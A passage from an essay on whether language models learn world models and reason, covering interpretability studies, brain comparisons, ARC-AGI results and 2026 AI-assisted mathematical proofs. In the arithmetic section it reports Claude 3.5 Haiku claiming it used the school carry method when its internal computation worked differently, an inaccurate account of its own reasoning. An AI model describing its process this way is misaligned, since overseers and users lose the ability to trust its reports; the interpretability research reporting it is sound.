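One possible objection is that the network could predict a planet's path without tracking its mass, which Newton's formula needs, because that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star. But the researchers had included two known forces from each test system in the extra training, which should have made up for this. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed.

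Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The models had learned Newton's law from text and can state it, but they could not recognise it in unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems.

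Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that much of the orbit network's failure came from its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network began training with no information about which tokens were neighbours. Its map of space was still distorted after training, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

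Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added some noise during training so that the networks would learn to handle small errors. A network given 100 past positions then learned Kepler's solution. From its inner activity, the researchers could read the size and shape of each ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly. When they gave a network just the last two positions, they could instead read the force almost exactly.

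Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. Over a short time step,

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{before}} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the change due to gravity, where **a** is the acceleration. A network that is given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute the acceleration.

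This shows that training on prediction can produce a representation of force, and that the original failure wasn't a limit of transformers in general. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. The networks that saw more of the past predicted better, so training for accuracy alone would favour ellipses. Finding the force in a network's activity also doesn't show that the network could use it for a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

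The difference would matter if a passing star gave the planet a sudden push. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep using positions from before the push, so its predictions would be wrong. A network that works from the force would need only two new positions to predict the new orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a system needs this kind of understanding to handle situations far outside its training data.

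## What has been found inside language models and brains

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can test whether a network uses the information in its activity, such as the force on a planet, which Liu and colleagues found there. They read a quantity from the activity, then change the activity and see whether the network's answer changes to match.

### Reading the activity and changing it

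While a transformer processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network updates the list. Suppose researchers want to know whether the list contains some quantity, such as how many brackets are open at that point. They fit a formula called a probe, which in its simplest form is

$$\hat{q} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

Here **h** is the list of numbers and $\hat{q}$ is the estimate of the quantity. The researchers choose **w** and $b$ to make the estimates as accurate as possible on some texts, then test the probe on others.

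A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. If it isn't, removing the information won't change the network's output.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give a clear example. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets, as in "([{}])". A probe could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting the part of the activity that the probe read made almost no difference to the answers. What mattered was the link through which the network looked back from a closing bracket to its partner. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. (The depth information may still have a use, since other tests suggested that the network draws on it when working out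 where to look.)

A probe can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes networks that count objects in pictures. Swapping some of their internal activity changed the count, even though probes could extract little about the count from that activity.

### Addition on a clock face

Eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and the clock starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do the same kind of sum on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, then worked out how it found the answers.

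The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the position of the hand's tip. For a number $a$ the angle is $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ sets how far the hand turns for each hour. The network then adds the two angles using a formula from school trigonometry, along with the matching one for sines:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

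Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score based on

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This amounts to turning the hand back by $c$ hours. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the hand is back at the start, which happens when $c$ is correct. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

A single clock isn't very precise. With $k = 1$, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but 36 and 38 score 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

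Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting the five clocks reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while deleting everything else slightly improved it.

Early in training, the network memorised its examples, so it did perfectly on those and badly on all other sums. The clock method then developed gradually, and the memorised answers faded because training penalised large weights. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, the network began to answer nearly all the unseen sums correctly. It had gone from looking up answers to using a rule, although its training task had stayed the same.

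Other networks trained on this task have learned a different method, nicknamed the "pizza". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the two methods can coexist in one network.

### How large models add

Large language models are much harder to analyse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their company, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million simpler parts called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They traced how the features influenced one another in the copy, then tested their findings by changing the activity inside the original model.

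To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People often describe this school method in writing, but the model hadn't used it.

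The same feature for 6 and 9 was active in some surprising places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead, so it was using a memorised fact about digits across different kinds of task.

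Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four other models use a messier method, which they call a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond to different properties of the numbers. Each neuron makes a range of answers slightly more likely, and together they make 158 the most likely. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The researchers conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor have a robust procedure.

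In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a later study of similar models, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that three mid-sized models add using a version of the clock method. These models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, which combines circles with a straight line that tracks size. One circle repeats every ten numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position on it. In one model, the researchers replaced the activity for a number with a point on the fitted spiral, which takes only nine values to describe. The replacement had about 86% of the original activity's effect on the answer.

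The most detailed account so far concerns how a model answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which represents the months in a circle. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle. When the researchers took the activity for "6 + 8" and put it into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they put the activity from the month question into "6 + 8", it tended to answer 14. In 63% of the month questions it got wrong, the model had computed the right sum but failed to convert it to the right month.

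Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of this computation for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The circle of months is another example of information that a probe can find but the model doesn't use for the calculation.

These results also suggest that the heuristics and the clocks are partly the same thing. For example, two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Each is a crude heuristic on its own, but the neurons fall into groups that track the sum on clocks of different sizes, and together the groups are enough to identify the sum. This is a learned rule, though less exact than the school procedure. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 98% of sums of two numbers below 100, and the other two models about 80% and 77%.

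### Two steps to Austin, and a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". Its features showed that it went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, although it could have memorised that Austin goes with Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside this two-step reasoning.

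Another experiment tested whether the model plans ahead. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line, whereas a system that improvised one word at a time would look for a rhyme only at the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers activated features for a different final word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

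These examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned words in about half the poems. The experiments show that a model trained to produce one token at a time can reason in steps and plan, but they don't show how often it does.

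### Board games and street maps

The best-known evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip opposing discs trapped between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", without the board or the rules. Its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another version, trained without any games that began with one particular opening, did nearly as well, so the network wasn't remembering whole games.

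Li and colleagues then used probes to recover the board from the network's activity. Simple probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while more complex ones got as few as 1.7% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later explained the difference. The network labels discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and simple probes work well once they use the same labels.

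When Li and colleagues edited the activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board. It made an average of 0.12 mistakes about which moves were now legal, compared with 2.68 without the edit. It did just as well with positions that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain by similarity to past games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven types of language model and also found support for a world model. But Nikankin and colleagues cite work suggesting that such a network predicts legal moves by combining many heuristics, which may also be how it produces an accurate board.

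The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a 2024 study in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The best one, trained on random routes, made a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was full of streets that don't exist. Forced detours also led to many more mistakes. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from having learned the true map.

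Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity almost perfectly, and could usually work out which intersection each turn would lead to. To test whether the network used the map, they edited the taxi's position on it so that the taxi seemed to be one turn away from its destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, and in none without the edit. The network also has a kind of compass that points towards the destination. Without the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

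The mistakes happened because the network sometimes lost track of its position. It represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the true position weakened and the network could confuse that position with another. Often this didn't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. In the test that produced the tangled map, 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, that fell to 2.7%.

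This is the best study of a world model so far, and it gives reason to doubt that a strange map in a network's output means there is a strange map inside the network. But Vafa's conclusion still looks right for the networks trained on efficient routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13–17% of intersections. A city with fixed streets is also far simpler than a kitchen or an economy, where nobody knows what a complete map would contain.

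### Lookup, similarity or a rule?

| Finding | Which kind of pattern-matching it supports |
|---|---|
| Clock-face addition | Lookup early in training, then a learned rule that covers every sum in its range. |
| 36 + 59 in Claude | A mixture. Lookup gives the last digit and a rough estimate gives the size. |
| Six months after August | A learned rule, since the same neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. |
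| Dallas to Austin | Lookup of two facts, with a step in between that also works for other states. |
| Planning a rhyme | Similarity of sound can suggest the final word, but leading up to it takes more than similarity. |
| Othello boards | Learned rules, which hold even on boards that no game can reach. |
| Taxi routes | A learned map. The mistakes come from similarity between its intersections. |

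Lookup alone can't explain any of these findings. The clearest rules come from small networks trained on one task with an exact answer, where researchers also know what to look for. The evidence from large models is more mixed. For example, Studdiford and Lupyan found some parts that responded to abstract relations and others that responded to content.

### Next-word prediction in the brain

Neuroscientists have studied people with a method similar to probing. They record brain activity while someone listens to a story and give the same story to a language model. They then fit a formula that estimates the brain's activity from the model's activity, and test it on parts of the story they left out of the fitting.

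In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to fit brain activity better, and the best model accounted for nearly all the predictable activity in some of the recordings. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues studied nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. As the patients listened to a podcast, their brain activity contained information about each word several hundred milliseconds before they heard it. Both teams took their results as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words, as predictive processing would suggest.

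The good fit has other possible explanations. Neighbouring words in a story are related, so brain activity caused by one word can carry information about the next, even if the brain predicts nothing. Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same early signs of the next word in the sound of the speech itself, which can't make predictions. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that the layers of a model that best predict the next word are not the ones that best match the brain. They suggest that training a model to predict words produces a rich description of language, which would resemble the brain's whether or not the brain predicts words.

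Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. In one widely used set, simple facts such as a sentence's length and position, together with the meanings of individual words, accounted for most of the fit.

Like a successful probe, a good fit between a model and brain recordings is not enough to show a shared mechanism. Researchers would also need to change something and see the brain and the model respond in the same way. Greta Tuckute and colleagues came closer to this in 2024 by using a model to choose sentences that should raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the intended effect in new volunteers. This is a stricter test than fitting old recordings, but the researchers changed what people read rather than intervening directly in their brains. Separate evidence, such as the extra time people take to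 read unexpected words, shows that people anticipate language, but not that they do it the same way a transformer does.

### Language and thought

The brain areas that process language show little activity when people reason about other things. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson made this case in Nature in 2024. When healthy people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code, they rely mostly on other brain networks. Some people with severe damage to their language areas can still play chess and do sums. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could no longer use word order to tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but could still solve subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered.

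The writer Benjamin Riley took this further in The Verge in 2025, arguing that if language is separate from thought, a system built on language can imitate communication but can't reason. The blogger rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, replies that this doesn't follow from Fedorenko's work. In the Nature article, she and her co-authors say that language "reflects" human thought, and a reflection preserves some of the structure of what it reflects. A system could therefore learn about reasoning from text, even though the human brain handles language and reasoning in different places.

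The blogger is right that the inference fails, because the brain studies show how people divide up the work, not that everything inside a language model corresponds to the language areas of the brain. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, many of the same features are active in its middle layers. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. So part of the model works on meanings that are largely independent of any one language.

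But the reply shows only that a model could learn to reason from text. In another 2024 article, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues judged that models had mastered the forms of language but were still unreliable at reasoning with it. They thought a model would probably need specialised parts for reasoning, which engineers could build in or which might develop during training. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues have since looked for such parts with tests that neuroscientists use to find the language areas in people. In 18 models they found units specialised for language, and switching those off severely damaged the models' language. They found units specialised for reasoning in only some models. Since one part of a network can serve many purposes, a model without a separate reasoning area may still be able to reason.

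### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model to behave like people and test how closely it resembles them. Marcel Binz and colleagues presented such a model, Centaur, in Nature in July 2025. They further trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than specialised psychological models did. It could also predict choices in some modified tasks, such as a game in which magic carpets replaced the original spaceships.

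In a critique published that December and reported by SciTechDaily, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task descriptions with the instruction "Please choose option A". A person who understood this would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving the correct answers from the original data. Liu and Ding attribute this to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data instead of the task. Centaur was trained only to predict choices, so the training may instead have weakened its ability to follow instructions. In either case, it must have been relying on something other than the instructions.

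Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test where people typically recall about seven.

Centaur's success shows that patterns in past choices are enough to predict many new ones. But it did not pass these tests, and its success leaves open how people make choices, including whether they match patterns as language models do. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find choices that it predicted well and an existing theory predicted badly, and then improved the theory. That needs only accurate predictions, whatever mechanism produces them.

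## Solving problems that nobody had solved before

If language models only recombine what people have written, they should fail on really new problems. Felin and Holweg's imaginary language model from 1633 fails this way when it repeats the consensus against Galileo, and Larson's argument implies that machines will miss any explanation that isn't already in their data. Such failure is the boldest prediction of the view that people explain and machines only predict, and researchers can now check it against the AI results of 2026.

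### What "new" can mean

A problem can be new to a system even if people have already solved it. In 1990, the philosopher Margaret Boden made a related distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that nobody has had before. A student who works out Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without having read it has done something impressive, even though the proof is more than 2,000 years old.

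A problem can also be new to everyone and still be easy. If someone picks two 50-digit numbers at random, almost certainly nobody has ever added them, but a child who knows the school method for addition can find the sum.

The prediction is most interesting for problems that known methods can't solve and that therefore need a new idea. Whether an idea is new is hard to define, because nearly every idea in mathematics or science adapts older ones. Two rough signs are that many experts had tried the problem and failed, and that the solution surprised them.

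### Puzzles and games without instructions

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, uses problems that are new to the system, though their authors know the answers. In the first two versions, the solver works out a change from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to another grid. One of the original puzzles has green lines on a black background. A small example in the same style looks like this, where G is green, Y is yellow and the dots are black:

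```
Before                 After
. G G G . G G G .      . G G G . G G G .
. G . G . G . . .      . G Y G . G . . .
. G G G . G G G .      . G G G . G G G .
```

Black squares turn yellow if green squares completely enclose them. The shape on the right has a gap, so its inside stays black. The test grid contains loops of other shapes and sizes. A method based on overall similarity would tend to fill the open shape too, because it closely resembles a closed one.

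The organisers' report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers looked for tasks that current systems fail, so low scores on a new version are weak evidence about AI in general. How long the scores stay low is more informative. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly competition on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

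The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, including actions spent exploring. A system that wins but takes many more actions than people therefore gets a low score. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

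*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, said that similar results on other interactive tests suggest "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". Much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed within six months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard set-up, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

The scores were much higher with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what is kept in its memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% for the September model, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects.

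Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the set-up with the higher score. The headline is too strong, because the model scored 62.7% without the adaptation. But a difference of about 37 points for the same model is large, and it is another example of a gap between competence and performance. The higher score is a better guide to what the network can do, provided that nobody built hints about the games into the software, while the lower score is a better guide to how the model will do in a set-up that nobody has adapted to it.

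Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the organisers as saying that Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels and built a precise symbolic model of each unfamiliar game. In one game, it wrote down which way a central hub was facing, how long each moving part was, and what each control did. Lake and colleagues thought that people learn Frostbite by building this kind of model.

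Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, felt vindicated. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that success on the test doesn't prove AGI. Developers can also practise on the published games, so the unpublished games are new to the model but not a new kind of problem. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test, because there is no known answer that could have leaked.

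### Three conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four others at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/5 it has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight diagonal directions. By refining this trick, Erdős got more pairs than any fixed multiple of *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. If $u(n)$ is the largest possible number of pairs, the conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every large enough $n$,

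$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. For some fixed $\varepsilon$, there are arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed the limit. The model supplied the idea, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has an inverse, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

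By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check the counterexample by working out the map's Jacobian determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but was highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The search therefore needed some idea of where to look, and Fable supplied at least part of that idea.

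The third conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> choices, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 variables. Some methods are faster than trying every choice, but under the hypothesis every method takes at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Adding a fixed number of variables would then double this minimum.

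On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found. Anthropic posted another, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

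This result is especially hard for Felin and Holweg to explain. Researchers had written many papers that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A model that rated claims by how often people make them would have supported the hypothesis, much as the imaginary model of 1633 supported Ptolemy's astronomy.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the 2026 results is about prime numbers. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime. Adding up these fractions gives an estimate, li(*x*), of how many primes there are up to *x*. The true number is written π(*x*). The hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859 is equivalent to a limit on the error:

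$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \quad \text{for all } x \ge 2657$$

For primes up to a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the limit on the error is 550. The true count is 78,498, so the error is 130.

Computers had confirmed Riemann's original statement in trillions of cases, and most experts believed it. Simply extending the pattern would have led to the same conclusion. But a proof has to cover every *x*, and a pattern can hold for a huge number of cases before it fails. A related conjecture from 1897 held for every number anyone had tried, but mathematicians disproved it in 1985.

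On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every deduction. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks that volunteers made within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the proof's conclusion was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard library, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

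Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. The starting point was an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which applies to a simpler version of the problem where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To count *N* solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial of degree *d* that has a zero at each solution, repeated at least *m* times. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so

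$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

The argument needs repeated zeros, and derivatives are the usual way to detect them. For instance, (*x* − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at 3. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work in a toy version of the problem, and he looked for a similar situation in the real one. This led him and Claude to "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. They hoped to imitate repeated zeros by applying these lifts in a chain. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or 1,000 lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He credits Claude with tens of contributions as surprising as this and writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

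So the idea came from several places. Stepanov provided the model for the argument, Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude found much of the route. Alpöge's timeline also begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about a determinant related to Stepanov's method. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

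Credit was even harder to divide for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about his progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

### Could these still be recombinations?

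One reason for doubt is that companies announce their successes, and with thousands of open problems available, AI might have solved only the few that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, said this was a reasonable question about the earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem. Forecasters hadn't thought it would be easy for machines either. Mowshowitz shows that in July the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s.

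Claude may have only combined Stepanov's method with theta lifts, both of which it had read about. But human mathematicians also combine methods they have read about, and their colleagues call the results new ideas if nobody had made the combination work before. If recombining known methods can lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, we have no reason to expect a system to fail on new problems just because it recombines.

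The results therefore refute the claim that a system trained on data can't find truths that people haven't found. They don't show what training on prediction alone can achieve, since these models were also trained with reinforcement learning. Nor do they settle whether machines can explain anything, because a proof can establish that a theorem is true without making clear why.

### Proof and understanding

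Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time proves that they total 5,050. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. This second proof also shows why the total is 5,050, so someone who understands it can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 almost as quickly.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an unintelligible proof doesn't give mathematicians what they want from a proof. Mathematicians can in principle follow an intelligible proof themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. They can also share its ideas and use them elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs are widely regarded as the gold standard for certainty, but think the flood of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

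Alpöge released his proof without a paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the real length was about 60,000, which is still more than most people will read. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University trusted the computer's check but told Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that he didn't understand the proof yet.

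*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists work done on the proof in the ten days after the announcement. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, less than a fiftieth of its original length. Michael Rubinstein directed several AI models in writing a 265-page explanation, and then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account in a similar way, identifying the steps still taken on trust. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof.

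First proofs have often been long and hard to follow. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to give an incomplete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof in 1824.

De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust also needs qualifying. People who compile the Lean code themselves don't have to take Alpöge's word, although they rely on computers and checking programs. A proof that people can read may also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft appeared that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

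Mathematicians had gained little understanding from the proof by the end of November, but calling it an "empty triumph" goes too far. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that hold if the hypothesis is true. Those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. The criticism also applies poorly to the other AI results. Nine mathematicians followed the unit-distance proof well enough to verify it, Tao could write an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, and researchers quickly simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

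Tao thinks mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion". This includes explaining and checking a proof, and eventually finding the "right proof" rather than the first one. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he called that last stage the most valuable part of the process. He also described AI's record at explaining mathematics as "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones.

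Tao's criticism supports part of the original contrast between people and machines. In 2026 AI systems are better at finding proofs than at explaining them, and the best explanations so far have come from people, often with AI's help. But this is a difference in how well each explains proofs, and the weakness Tao describes is common among human mathematicians too.

### Choosing what to ask

The mathematical problems are all stated exactly, and a computer or a few experts can check a proposed answer fairly quickly. Success on them is weaker evidence of ability in fields such as history or management, where a wrong theory can survive for decades.

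People also posed all these problems, and most had been recognised challenges for decades before a model solved them. With the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge also chose the toy version that led to the method. This is consistent with Felin and Holweg's view that formulating problems is the higher skill. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) suggests that the greatest change may come when people and AI together discover questions nobody had thought to ask.

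The MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof and his colleague Slava Gerovitch expect AI to help with this by making new kinds of questions possible. A good test would be whether a model, without being given a topic, can propose a conjecture or definition that mathematicians then find worth years of work. That evidence cannot exist yet, because the first of these results is only seven months old.

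## Moral judgement in people and in models

For the 2023 essay, Jeffrey Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to make Mars habitable for humans, a question whose answer no program can check the way it can check a proof. Chomsky and colleagues printed the conversation as evidence of what they called "the moral indifference born of unintelligence".

### The Mars exchange

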